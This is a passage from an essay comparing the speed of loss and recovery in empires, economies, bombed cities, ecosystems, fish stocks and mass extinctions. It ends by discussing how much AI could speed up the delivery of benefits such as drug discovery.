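Roman and colleagues also list eight empires that don't suit their formula, including the Roman, Byzantine and Ottoman empires. Rome built up its administration as it expanded and then stayed near its greatest size for a long time. Byzantium repeatedly reorganized its army and government and regained some of its losses between contractions. The Ottomans also reformed their administration and faced strong rivals throughout. These are reasonable grounds for not fitting a single-peaked curve, but they exclude some of the best-known states that adapted or partly recovered.

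Rome gives less support to Seneca than its reputation suggests. Bardi estimates that Roman civilization took about seven centuries to peak and three to fall in the west, but this counts from when Rome was a small town. In *The Growth and Decline of the Western Roman Empire*, Roman and Palmer (2019) examined the empire's army size, territory and the silver content of its coins from 500 BCE to 500 CE. They found that all three are well approximated by sine and cosine curves, which fall as slowly as they rise. The main exception is the year 395, when the empire divided in two and the western government abruptly lost 55 percent of its land, but that land went to an eastern government that survived for another thousand years.

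How long an empire's rise and fall appear to take depends on what counts as its beginning and end. In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) studied a larger sample of 168 empires and measured their size by the number of modern countries they covered. The average empire grew for the first 80 percent of its life and shrank a little in the remaining 20 percent. When it ended, it was still about as large as its lifetime average. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically did not shrink before they disappeared.

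The average empire in the sample was also about two-thirds of its greatest size when it began, which weakens the apparent evidence for slow growth and sudden ruin. Empires seem to appear almost as suddenly as they vanish, probably because a new ruler often takes over the land, towns and tax collectors of an old one. In those cases, the dates record a change of ruler. If a dynasty takes ten years to conquer a kingdom that others spent three centuries building, those ten years understate how long the kingdom took to build. They also understate how long it would take to destroy if most of it survives the conquest.

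The political scientist Rein Taagepera compiled much of the data on the size of empires by measuring their areas in historical atlases. He reports in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997) that large states typically spent about 130 years above half their greatest size, and that this hadn't changed in five thousand years. States that expanded faster also tended to contract sooner. An army can win territory as quickly as it can lose it, so conquest is a poor model for slow construction. Area can even rise while a state weakens. The Ottoman Empire lost rich and populous land in the Balkans but made up the area on the map by extending its claims deeper into the Sahara.

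### How slow declines drop out of the record

Tainter defines collapse as rapid, so his sample excludes slow declines. If a hundred states each lost most of their territory, thirty within three decades and seventy over two centuries, a historian using his definition would list only the thirty fast cases.

The definition also leads historians to disagree about which cases qualify. Tainter calls the end of the Western Roman Empire a collapse, Gibbon called it a decline and fall, and other historians call it a "slow collapse". Roman and Palmer point out that a process is rapid only relative to some timescale, and a century is short compared with the thousand years of Roman history.

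A similar problem can affect databases that don't record speed. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) lists beginning and end dates for more than 440 states over about five thousand years. It excludes thirty other political units, including the Maya and the Indus Valley civilization, because some may not have qualified as states and others had dates that were contested or uncertain by decades. Excluding uncertain dates is sensible in a study of lifespans, but it tends to leave out slow endings, because a state that fades away over a century is less likely to have a clear end date than one whose capital falls to an army.

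Other filters remove states that collapsed quickly. *Cliopatria*, a database of political units from 3400 BCE to 2024, compares the size and duration of nearly 700 large units that lasted at least fifty years. Most of them, including the largest, survived for only a few centuries. The comparison would exclude a conqueror's realm that rose and fell within a single generation, however large it was.

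### Population declines in prehistory

Archaeologists can avoid some of these problems by studying populations, because they can track a population without deciding when a state began or ended. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) combined evidence from 16 regions over 30,000 years. They used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough index of population size. They then fitted a curve of steady growth to each region's index and found 154 downturns, which were periods when the index fell significantly below the curve.

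The median downturn lasted 98 years. On average, the population reached its lowest point 55 percent of the way through, so the decline took slightly longer than the rebound. Most declines were moderate, and only about a third cut the index by more than half.

But the rebounds were usually incomplete. A downturn ended in this study when the index returned to the range that the growth curve predicted, and in 86 percent of cases the index was still below its earlier level at that point. The paper's median recovery score is 0.64, which by its formula means that the population had regained about 78 percent of what it had lost. A typical population might lose 100 people over 54 years and regain 78 over the next 44. It would shrink by about 1.9 people a year and then grow almost as fast, by about 1.8. These figures are rough because they combine averages from different downturns. They also cover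 only the time until a downturn ended, and full recovery usually took longer.

Radiocarbon dating tends to obscure sudden losses. Each date is uncertain, often by decades, so a population that halved in one year of plague would appear to shrink gradually. Riris and colleagues also excluded downturns of ten years or less because these were more likely to be statistical artefacts. Their results are therefore good evidence that long population declines were common, but weak evidence that very fast ones were rare. In better-documented cases, even catastrophic losses were sometimes slow. The depopulation of the Americas after Europeans arrived took centuries, and a long decline in the rural population preceded the fall of Western Rome.

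The paper's main conclusion is more hopeful: populations that had more frequent downturns lost less in each one and recovered more fully. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups, but they became better at withstanding them. The paper suggests that survivors learned about their land and built wider networks for sharing knowledge. However, it calculates frequency by dividing the number of downturns so far by the length of the current one. Short downturns therefore count as more frequent, and they may also be milder, so the method itself could produce some of the link between frequency and resilience. Learning from a disaster also requires survivors and enough time before the next one.

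### Do states become more fragile with age?

A state may weaken for decades before an invasion ends it. One way to look for such weakening is to check whether older states have a higher hazard rate, or chance of ending in the next year.

The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues, including Kemp, studied 324 premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to last for millennia. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years. The pattern for states was similar in Europe, the Americas and China, according to Washington State University, where one of the researchers works. Resilience reports that it also appeared in both of the team's databases.

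Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) concludes that droughts, coups and conquests are often "just triggers", as the archaeologist Tim Kohler puts it. The same drought might destroy an old state but only inconvenience a young one. Possible reasons why states weaken with age include environmental damage, rising inequality and the kind of complexity that Tainter describes, but the study doesn't show which was responsible.

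Earlier work found that an empire's risk of ending did not rise with age. Samuel Arbesman (2011) studied about forty empires and concluded that they were as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. Ciliberti found the same in his larger sample, in which empires lasted 298 years on average. If this risk is constant, an average of 298 years means that an empire has about a 15 percent chance of ending in the next fifty years, whether it is new or five centuries old.

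The studies may disagree partly because they cover different states and date their endings differently. In Ciliberti's sample, the Roman and Byzantine empires are one state that lasted more than a thousand years, but each Chinese dynasty is a separate state. He also acknowledges that his statistical test can't prove that risk is constant, only that the data don't clearly contradict it. Such a test could miss a moderate rise in risk during a state's early years.

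Scheffer's larger sample is probably the better evidence, but it shows when states ended, not how much they lost or how quickly. A risk that rises with a state's age is compatible with either a long decline or a sudden fall, but it does suggest that people had decades in which they might have repaired the weaknesses, if they could recognize them. If Arbesman is right, a state's age would have given them no warning.

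### Who lost when a state fell

An end date in these databases doesn't necessarily mark a disaster. Kemp warns that it may record the ruin of a whole society, a coup that replaced one dynasty with another, or a change of government such as Rome's transition from republic to empire. A state's territory is also a poor measure of welfare. Nazi Germany's loss of its conquests in three years counts as a rapid decline in the table of empires, but it was a liberation for most people in the occupied countries.

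Kemp argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that early states often lived by extracting food and labour from people who couldn't easily leave. When such a state fell, its rulers lost most of what they had, but many of its subjects escaped taxes and forced work. Kemp cites skeletal evidence suggesting that people in former Roman lands grew taller and healthier after the empire fell. He expects the collapse of a modern state to be far more harmful, because its citizens depend on it for much more.

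Better lives for survivors can hide earlier harm. Famine and war killed many people as states broke up, which sometimes left more land and food for each survivor. Taller skeletons show that later generations ate better, but not whether this made up for the deaths.

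## Damage and recovery in economies and cities

Economies are easier to measure than empires because governments have counted jobs and output regularly for decades. American unemployment usually rises about twice as fast as it falls, which is close to the asymmetry in share indices. But the speed of a loss doesn't reliably predict how much people eventually lose. Some bombed cities recovered within a few years, while banking crises have left countries permanently poorer than they would otherwise have been.

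### Why unemployment rises faster than it falls

Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson (2019), in *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles*, measured American unemployment from January 1948 to February 2020. They counted only swings of at least 1.5 percentage points, which gave ten contractions and ten expansions. Unemployment rose by an average of 1.9 points a year in contractions and fell by an average of 0.9 points a year in expansions. The average contraction lasted 27 months and the average expansion lasted 59 months.

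An employer can dismiss a hundred people in an afternoon, but each of them then has to find a vacancy, and many of the first jobs they find don't last. In Dupraz and colleagues' model, workers pass through several short jobs before they settle in a stable one. Slow matching alone did not reproduce the asymmetry between fast job loss and slow rehiring. Bursts of layoffs were also necessary, and these appeared once the model included the assumption that employers don't cut wages. When demand for labour drops, firms dismiss people instead of lowering pay. When demand rises, they mostly raise pay, so a boom reduces unemployment by less than a slump increases it.

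The word "plucking" comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who compared output to a string stretched along the underside of a board. When plucked downwards, the string springs back, but it can't rise above the board. If the economy works like this, deeper slumps should lead to larger recoveries, but the size of a boom should be unrelated to the size of the next slump. The American data fit both predictions. For each extra percentage point that unemployment rose in a contraction, it fell by about 1.1 extra points in the following expansion. Larger expansions were not followed by larger contractions.

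This differs from Bardi and Tainter's account of whole societies, in which growth builds up the burden that later speeds the decline. Dupraz and colleagues found no sign of a similar pattern in recessions. Some economists have proposed a "forest fire" theory, in which a long boom leaves more weak firms and unsuitable jobs for the next recession to destroy. But the three longest expansions before 2007, which began in 1961, 1982 and 1992, all ended in fairly mild recessions.

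Twenty swings in one country can't rule the theory out. The kind of boom may also matter more than its length. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, a review by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, describes a study of 14 advanced countries from 1870 to 2008 in which expansions with more borrowing tended to lead to deeper recessions. The review also cites a study that found no such effect of credit.

In the plucking model, slumps and booms don't cancel out, so removing all economy-wide shocks would lower average unemployment from 5.7 to 3.8 percent. In models with symmetrical swings, the benefit of a steadier economy is close to zero. The plucking model therefore provides a good argument for preventing slumps, but the argument depends on the limit to how far a boom can reduce unemployment. It would still hold if unemployment fell as quickly as it rose.

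### The fast recovery after 2020

The pandemic tested the idea that slow matching delays recovery. American unemployment jumped from 3.5 percent in February 2020 to 14.7 percent in April, then fell by 8 points by November. Hall and Kudlyak (2022), in *The Unemployed with Jobs and without Jobs*, note that unemployment took ten years to fall by 6.5 points after the 2007–09 recession. In December 2021 the rate was only 0.4 points above its pre-pandemic level.

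Hall and Kudlyak attribute the difference to the kind of unemployment. The whole increase between February and April came from temporary layoffs, in which employers sent people home but expected to call them back. Most did return, so neither they nor their employers had to search for a match. The number of unemployed people without a job to return to kept rising until November, when it reached 4.9 percent of the labour force.

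Gertler, Huckfeldt and Trigari (2021), in *Temporary Layoffs, Loss-of-Recall, and Cyclical Unemployment Dynamics*, show that unemployed people return to work faster when they still have a link to their employer. Between 1978 and 2019, about 43 percent of Americans on temporary layoff were back at work a month later, compared with 23 percent of other unemployed people and 26 percent of those who had just lost the prospect of recall. Differences in the workers' backgrounds or industries explained little of the gap. In 2020 the government gave firms nearly a trillion dollars in forgivable loans. Gertler and colleagues estimate that the loans saved jobs partly by preserving these links.

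Even in this quick recovery, unemployment rose about five times as fast as it fell, going up 11 points in two months and down 8 in the next seven. In an ordinary recession it rises only twice as fast as it falls, yet the recovery takes years longer. The ratio of the two speeds is therefore a poor guide to how long recovery takes.

### Lasting loss and slow recovery

An economy can return to full employment and still be poorer than it would have been without the slump. In *Growth Dynamics* (2008), Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena examined records from 190 countries and found no significant rebound after financial crises. Growth usually returned to its normal rate but didn't speed up enough to recover the lost output. They estimated the average lasting loss at 5 percent of output after a balance-of-payments crisis (in which a country runs short of foreign currency), 10 percent after a banking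 crisis, and 15 percent when both happened together. *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) extends the finding to all types of recession.

A lasting loss differs from a slow recovery. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and grows by 3 percent annually, and a banking crisis cuts its output to 90. If normal growth then resumes, output returns to 100 in under four years, which is a quick recovery. But output stays 10 percent below the path it would have followed without the crisis. After 24 years it is 183 instead of 203, and the economy reaches every later level of output about three and a half years late. By contrast, an economy that takes thirty years to return to its old path recovers very slowly but has no lasting loss.

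Actual recoveries from banking crises take longer than in this example. Cerra and colleagues cite a study by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff of 100 such crises, in which income per person took an average of eight years to return to its earlier level.

Economists disagree about how much of the gap a crisis causes. If a boom had pushed output to an unsustainable level beforehand, the old path was never a realistic standard. Cerra and Saxena reply that countries don't typically grow unusually fast before a crisis. American productivity growth had begun to slow before the 2008 crisis, so some of the later shortfall might have occurred anyway. But Teulings and Zubanov, who used a different statistical method and data from 99 countries in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, also found an output loss of about 10 percent after banking crises, with little sign of recovery.

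The United States seems to recover from recessions more fully than most countries. Studies of American recessions often find that most of the lost output returns, but Cerra and colleagues report that this pattern largely disappears in data from other countries. The evidence for the plucking model is also American, so other economies may not recover as fully.

Losses can last because people and firms change during a slump. People who are out of work for years lose skills or stop looking for jobs. Firms cut research and investment, and people who graduate into a weak economy earn less for a long time. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* finds that some American slumps in demand permanently reduced employment and investment but hardly affected output per worker. The losses came through long-term unemployment and people leaving the labour force, and fell disproportionately on the least productive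 workers.

Wars and depressions cause much larger losses. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2010) studied collapses in household spending in 24 countries, using records that begin between 1890 and 1914. Most of the collapses it identified happened during the two world wars and the Great Depression. On average, spending fell by about 30 percent over about six years. Roughly half of the fall was later reversed, leaving a lasting loss of about 15 percent.

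An economy growing at 2 percent a year takes about 18 years to add what a 30 percent fall removes. These disasters removed it in six years, about three times as fast. Six years is still long enough for governments to act, although many were fighting the wars that caused the losses.

Long-run losses vary widely around the averages. The Second World War lowered French consumption by only about 7 percent in the long run, which was typical of many European countries in the sample. For South Korea, Nakamura and colleagues treat the years from 1940 to 1960 as one long disaster covering both the Second World War and the Korean War, and they estimate that it permanently lowered consumption by 48 percent. That loss is relative to the path consumption would otherwise have followed, and South Koreans are still far richer now than they were in 1940.

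That gap depends on how the model treats the postwar boom. Many countries grew very quickly for about 25 years, and the model allows each country a different normal growth rate for that period. If some of that growth was recovery from the war, the model counts it as normal growth and overestimates the lasting loss.

Civil wars also do lasting damage. Cerra and Saxena found a partial rebound after them, which made them look less harmful in the long run than financial crises. Mueller (2012), in a comment on *Growth Dynamics*, showed that their coding of the wars misrepresented the effect. With the coding corrected, the average civil war reduced output by 18 percent, more than any other type of crisis in the study. Novta and Pugacheva (2020), in *The Macroeconomic Costs of Conflict*, estimate that income per person is about 28 percent lower ten years after a conflict begins. Some of those conflicts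 were still going on then, so this figure reflects both continuing damage and failure to recover.

### Bombed cities and districts

Bombed cities provide the best evidence that people can recover quickly from destruction. American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War and destroyed nearly half of their buildings. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002) tested whether those cities stayed smaller by comparing each city's growth from 1940 to 1947 with its growth from 1947 to 1960. They used the numbers of deaths and ruined buildings to isolate the effect of the bombing. The cities that had suffered most grew fastest afterwards. Within about 15 years, the typical city had regained its prewar size relative to the others.

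Nagasaki returned to its pre-war population trend by about 1960, and Hiroshima by about 1975. Their recovery suggests that people had lasting reasons to live in those places, such as harbours, flat land and railways. If large cities owed their size only to past accidents of growth, a bombed city would have had no reason to regain its old rank.

The pattern of activity within Hiroshima recovered much faster, returning to its pre-war state within five years. The atomic bomb had destroyed the city centre but spared the outskirts, and *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* uses newly digitized records to follow where people lived and worked afterwards. The paper attributes the recovery mainly to the advantages of density, since shops, firms and residents all benefit from having many others nearby. But density at first favoured the surviving outskirts. People had reason to go back to an empty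 centre only if they expected others to do the same, so a shared memory of where the centre had been may have helped to restore it.

Vietnam gives a similar result for the countryside. *The Long Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2006) uses American military records of the bombs dropped on 584 districts. Bombers may have chosen districts that were already poorer or richer than the rest, so the paper relies on distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam. Districts near the border suffered heavier bombing because of their location, whatever their earlier prosperity. By 2002, 27 years after the war ended, the bombing had no robust negative effect on poverty, consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density. The study shows that the districts had caught up by then, but not how quickly.

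Both studies compare places within one country, and they show that bombed places did not stay behind places that were spared. Such comparisons miss losses that the whole country shares. If a war makes every district 20 percent poorer, no district falls behind the others. A city can also regain its size because people move there from elsewhere, which does not undo the deaths. The results are therefore compatible with the large national losses that Nakamura and colleagues found in Asia.

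A city's overall recovery can also hide lasting harm to some of its neighbourhoods. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes a study of Tokyo's neighbourhoods after the firebombing. Decades later, even after Japan's long boom, the worst-hit neighbourhoods were slightly worse off than others and slightly less likely to have a registered neighbourhood association.

Laos has recovered less well. The United States bombed it heavily during the Vietnam War, and JPRI's *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) presents a study similar to Miguel and Roland's. It uses distance from the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route, to separate the effect of the bombs from earlier differences between areas. Heavily bombed areas were still poorer decades later. Many bombs had failed to explode and remained in the ground, where they continued to kill people and made land dangerous to farm.

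### What has to survive

Share prices can recover faster still. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index dropped about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them in the next twenty. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by American regulators, traced the crash to a very large automated sale of futures contracts when traders were already nervous. Fast trading programs passed the contracts back and forth while other buyers withdrew. An automatic safeguard then halted trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed.

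The companies behind the shares still had their factories, staff and customers, so buyers had good reason to return. The safeguard also acted as quickly as prices fell, faster than any committee could have. Even so, some investors had sold at absurd prices, and the exchanges had to cancel thousands of trades.

Much of what made the Japanese cities productive survived the bombing, as much of what makes an economy productive survives a brief drop in share prices. Most of their inhabitants were alive and knew how to run a factory or a railway. Japan still had a working government, and the bombed cities could draw on food, materials and workers from the rest of the country. Vietnam's districts also belonged to a state that could direct help to them. Buildings are expensive, but people who know how to build them can replace them in a few years.

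A banking crisis breaks links between lenders and firms, and between firms and workers, that took years to form, even though it destroys no buildings. The fast recovery of 2020 supports this explanation, because the workers who kept their link to an employer returned to work soonest. Skills that fade during years of unemployment are also harder to replace than a factory roof. Visible destruction can therefore be a misleading measure of how long a loss will last.

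Recovery also requires the harm to stop. Hiroshima suffered one attack and then had decades of peace, whereas South Korea had only five years between the end of one war and the start of another. In Laos, unexploded bombs kept doing damage after the bombing ended.

Outside help probably contributed to recovery too. France and Japan both received American aid after 1945 and could trade with countries that the war had damaged much less. All of the places in these studies could get supplies, money or expertise from elsewhere, so their recovery times can't be applied to a disaster that affects the whole world.

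## Collapse and recovery in ecosystems

Bombed cities began to recover once the bombing stopped. Many damaged ecosystems also begin to recover once the cause of the damage is gone, and regain much of what they lost within a few decades. But some stay damaged long afterward, because the damage has changed how the ecosystem works.

### How a clear lake turns murky

The standard example is a shallow lake that receives phosphorus from farms and sewers. Phosphorus makes algae grow, but the water stays clear at first, perhaps for decades, because plants on the lake bed take up nutrients, hold the mud in place and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae.

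Eventually the algae grow dense enough to shade the plants. As plants die, waves stir up the bare mud and more algae survive, so the water gets darker and more plants die. This feedback can complete the change within a few years, even if phosphorus levels stop rising. A *tipping point* is the level of stress beyond which a system's own dynamics move it to a different state.

Reducing the phosphorus to just below the tipping point won't clear the lake, because the plants that kept it clear are gone. The phosphorus has to fall far enough for the algae to thin out without the plants. This is an example of *hysteresis*, in which a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

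Suppose a lake turns murky at 100 micrograms of phosphorus per litre but clears only at 50. At 75 it can be clear or murky, depending on which it was before. If the phosphorus rises from 20 by 2 micrograms a year, the lake stays clear for 40 years and then turns murky in perhaps three. If people start cutting the phosphorus by 2 micrograms a year as soon as the lake starts to turn murky, it takes 25 years to start clearing. Real lakes can take longer, because their mud releases stored phosphorus.

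The lake collapses quickly because the feedback causes most of the change. Recovery is slow mainly because people must first remove half of the phosphorus. After that, the feedback runs the other way and the lake may clear about as quickly as it darkened. The comparison also depends on when the timing starts. Measured from the first extra phosphorus, the loss in this example took 43 years and the recovery took less than 30.

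*A spatial regime shift from predator to prey dominance in a large coastal ecosystem* uses the term *regime shift* for any abrupt and long-term change in an ecosystem's structure and functions. Only some regime shifts involve feedbacks that hold the new state in place, and these shifts are especially hard to predict and reverse. A steep decline doesn't require a tipping point, as Bardi's model of a shrinking resource shows.

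How fast stress increases can also matter. Chaparro-Pedraza (2021), in *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems*, modelled species that evolve as their environment changes. In the model, a fast change could cause a regime shift before the stress reached the tipping point, because the species had too little time to adapt.

### How long a shift takes

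Cooper, Willcock and Dearing (2020), in *Regime shifts occur disproportionately faster in larger ecosystems*, collected 42 documented regime shifts, of which 25 were in the sea, 13 in fresh water and 4 on land. Larger ecosystems took longer to shift, but not in proportion to their size. The fitted relationship is

duration = c × area^0.22,

where c is a constant. An ecosystem ten times as large therefore takes only about 1.7 times as long to shift, so it loses about six times as much area each year.

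The formula gives a collapse time of 49 years, once collapse starts, for an ecosystem the size of the Amazon rainforest, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10 to 260 years. It gives 15 years for the Caribbean coral reefs, with an interval of 5 to 50. The Amazon is about 275 times as large as the reefs but would take only about three times as long to collapse. Caribbean coral cover fell by 80 percent between 1977 and 2001, which is slower than the central estimate but within the interval.

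Cooper and colleagues suggest that the same stress can cause failures in several parts of a large ecosystem at once, and that each failure can spread to neighbouring parts, as bush fires do. Their computer simulations partly support this. Systems made of separate compartments shifted more slowly, while networks with a few highly connected hubs tended to shift faster.

The relationship between size and duration held when Cooper and colleagues removed any single case, and when they randomly changed the durations by up to half. But size explains only about half of the variation in duration. Based on the four cases on land, which include the Sahara, duration also seems to rise more steeply with size there than in water. The Amazon might therefore take considerably longer than 49 years to collapse.

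The choice of cases is a more serious limit. Cooper and colleagues searched for terms such as "abrupt shift", "tipping point" and "irreversible". They kept a case only if the change had lasted throughout the original study or people had deliberately reversed it, which excluded ecosystems that recovered unaided. They also measured each change from the first clear departure from the previous trend, which leaves out the years when stress was building. We can use their sample to compare large ecosystems with small ones, but not to estimate how often damaged ecosystems collapse quickly or fail to recover.

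### How many ecosystems recover

A sample chosen to study recovery gives more hopeful results. *Rapid Recovery of Damaged Ecosystems* (Jones and Schmitz, 2009) reviewed 240 studies of ecosystems after logging, oil spills, overfishing and other disturbances had stopped. Everything the researchers measured had recovered in 83 studies, some of it in 90, and none of it in 67. Average recovery times were typically around 10 years, but forests took 42. Ecosystems with several kinds of damage took longest, at 56 years.

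These averages include only what had recovered by the end of each study, so they are probably too low for damaged ecosystems in general. Suppose loggers clear ten forests, of which three recover in 20 years and seven need a century. In a study that ends after 30 years, the average recovery time will be 20 years.

But some of the apparent failures to recover were probably unfinished recoveries. Of the studies that reported something unrecovered, 54 percent had probably not run long enough to show whether it would recover. Only 5 percent of all the studies showed conclusively that an ecosystem was stuck in a different state. This suggests that lasting hysteresis is uncommon, although Jones and Schmitz searched for the words "resilience" and "recovery", which may have favoured ecosystems that recover.

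*Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems*, a later paper, reaches the more cautious conclusion that complete recovery is rare. The median recovery rate was 2.9 percent a year. At that rate, most damaged ecosystems would recover within decades, but recovery slowed over time.

Estimates of recovery time also depend on what researchers measure. *A global review of past land use, climate, and active vs. passive restoration effects on forest recovery* found that abundance, diversity and nutrient cycling in forests returned to normal, on average, within a few decades. It adds that the original mix of species may take much longer to return, because some old-forest species spread slowly or never come back.

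Even an ecosystem that eventually recovers in full has fewer organisms and less species diversity in the meantime. *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt* (Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues, 2017) uses data from 3,035 plots to estimate an annual shortfall during recovery of 46 to 51 percent in the abundance of organisms and 27 to 33 percent in species diversity. These shortfalls can be added up over time, like the missing books in the burned library. A shortfall of one half for 22 years, the average time since recovery began in the abundance data, is equivalent to a total loss for 11 years.

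The true shortfall may be smaller. In more than a third of the measurements, the damaged site started with more of what was being measured than the undamaged one, and Moreno-Mateos and colleagues counted this excess as a loss. That makes sense for nitrogen in a polluted lake, but less sense for saplings in a young forest.

### Fish stocks after a collapse

Many fish stocks have long records because governments assess them regularly. Hutchings and Reynolds (2004), in *Marine Fish Population Collapses*, identified the steepest 15-year decline in each of 90 populations and tracked its recovery over the next 15 years. By the end of that period, only 12 percent had fully recovered, all of them herring or related species. Another 40 percent had hardly recovered.

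This comparison isn't a fair test of the speed asymmetry, because it sets the worst 15 years of decline against whatever 15 years came next. That would make losses look faster even in a population that rose and fell at the same speed. A fair test would also look for each population's fastest 15 years of growth. Continued fishing also held back some recoveries. Populations returned to an average of 39 percent of their earlier size where fishing pressure fell, compared with 29 percent where it didn't.

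Neubauer, Jensen and colleagues (2013) found in *Resilience and recovery of overexploited marine populations* that stocks could recover quickly from moderate overfishing, but that prolonged, intense overfishing delayed recovery and made its timing much less certain.

*Demographics and recovery potential of exploited marine teleosts* (Keith, Bowlby and colleagues, 2026) simulated 77 fish stocks and found that 62 were highly likely to double within 20 years if fishing stopped. But doubling may still fall far short of recovery. In Hutchings and Reynolds's sample of 232 populations, the median population had at some point lost 83 percent of its breeding fish, and doubling the remaining 17 percent would restore it to only about a third of its earlier size.

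Some fish stocks have recovered fully. *Long-Term Recovery Patterns and Limited Spillover of Large Predatory Fish* (García-Rubies, Hereu and Zabala, 2013) estimated that fish in a Mediterranean reserve needed 25 to 35 years to approach the greatest total weight the area could support. In the United States, NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* counts 51 stocks rebuilt since 2000, but the environmental group NRDC reports in *By the Numbers* that 11 of the first 50 later became overfished again.

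The northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador is a famous example of slow recovery. Fleets caught 810,000 tonnes of it in 1968. Between 1989 and 1995, the estimated weight of spawning cod fell by about 99 percent. Canada imposed a moratorium in 1992, which put about 30,000 people out of work, and did not reopen the commercial fishery until 2024.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that there are now 542,000 tonnes of spawning cod, still well below the 1989 level. It gives a 70 percent probability that the stock is in the "Healthy Zone". The campaign group Oceana Canada objects, in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026), that this status largely reflects changed benchmarks. According to Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod Fishery Recovery*, the government lowered the threshold below which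 the stock counts as critically depleted from about 790,000 tonnes to 260,000 in 2023.

According to the government's own assessment, the stock's status appears to have improved by more than the change in biomass supports, because the benchmarks were revised. But the cod do seem to be increasing. The estimated weight of spawning fish rose by 60 percent between 2024 and 2026.

The cod stock stayed small for decades after fishing had fallen sharply. The cause may be hysteresis, as in the murky lake, or a change in the ocean. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991 and has not returned to its earlier level. Jake Rice, a former chief scientist at Fisheries and Oceans Canada, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that changes in the ocean had lowered the number of cod the area could support. If Rice is right, the old stock is the wrong standard for recovery, just as an unsustainable boom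 is the wrong standard for an economy.

### Mass extinctions

Mass extinctions show a much larger difference between the speeds of loss and recovery. The most severe happened at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, and killed most marine species. Dating of volcanic ash beds in China suggests that the main marine extinction lasted about 60,000 years, give or take 48,000. Complex marine ecosystems took roughly 8 million years to return, more than a hundred times the central estimate for the extinction. Some animal groups diversified much sooner, and repeated episodes of warming probably delayed the rest.

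The extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, 66 million years ago, was probably faster. An asteroid hit what is now Mexico and threw up material that darkened the sky, and about three quarters of species died out. The fossil record is too coarse to show how long the extinctions took, but the worst of the darkness probably lasted no more than a few years. Some groups of plankton took about 10 million years to regain their earlier diversity.

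Life returned to the impact site much sooner. In 2016 scientists drilled into Chicxulub, the crater left by the asteroid. Burrows and microscopic fossils in the rock showed that organisms were living there within years of the impact and a productive ecosystem had formed within 30,000 years. Survivors could drift or swim into the crater from elsewhere, but diversity could return only as new species evolved to replace those that had died out.

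### What carries over to human societies

Feedback can also make human institutions fail suddenly. If enough customers withdraw their money from a bank, others follow for fear that the bank will run out of cash, and a bank that was sound a week earlier may close. Reassuring the customers who started the run won't reopen the bank. As with the lake, years of apparent stability are weak evidence that the bank could withstand more stress.

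The recovery times of ecosystems are a poor guide to those of societies. Forests can recover only as fast as trees grow, and lost diversity returns only as fast as species evolve, but people can rebuild from written plans and copy institutions that work elsewhere. The relationship between size and speed of collapse may also differ. Cooper and colleagues found that larger ecosystems collapse disproportionately quickly, but they expect larger social and economic systems to collapse disproportionately slowly. Adding social collapses to their data moved the result in the expected direction, but they had too few cases for a proper test.

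People can also foresee a collapse and try to prevent it, but they may still act too late. Rice recalls that the first warnings about northern cod came in the assessments of 1985 and 1986. By 1990 scientists were more certain that the stock was declining but were still trying to work out whether foreign fleets, seals or unreported catches were to blame. The government closed the fishery in July 1992, at least six years after the first warnings.

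## How quickly AI could deliver large benefits

People and natural processes built the states, economies and ecosystems in the historical record without AI. AI could speed up construction. If it let people cure diseases or build power stations ten times as fast, construction would overtake destruction wherever destruction had been only two or three times as fast, unless AI also sped up destruction. The claim that destruction outpaces construction therefore depends on construction staying slow even with advanced AI.

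### What intelligence cannot hurry

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an optimistic essay by Dario Amodei, gives some of the best reasons to expect slow construction. Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude. He lists what would hold back even a very intelligent machine. Experiments on cells and animals take time because living things grow at their own pace. Data can be scarce. Particle physicists, for example, have more theories than they can test because accelerators supply so little data. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, and physical laws set limits that no design can overcome. Laws, habits and the need for people's consent also slow the spread of things that work.

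Amodei nevertheless expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years' worth of biological progress in the five to ten years after someone builds "powerful AI". He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He is very sceptical that even such a system could deliver a century of progress in one year.

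Waiting limits how much AI can speed up a project. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with six years of thinking, analysis and paperwork and four years of waiting for cells, animals and patients. If AI does the first part a hundred times as fast, that part takes about three weeks instead of six years. But the drug still takes just over four years, so the whole project is only about two and a half times as fast.

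A tenfold speed-up therefore depends on running many projects at once. A hundred teams that each need four years per drug can finish an average of 25 drugs a year, although the first ones still take four years. This works only if the projects don't have to wait for each other's results. Amodei thinks many, and perhaps most, major discoveries in biology are independent in this way.

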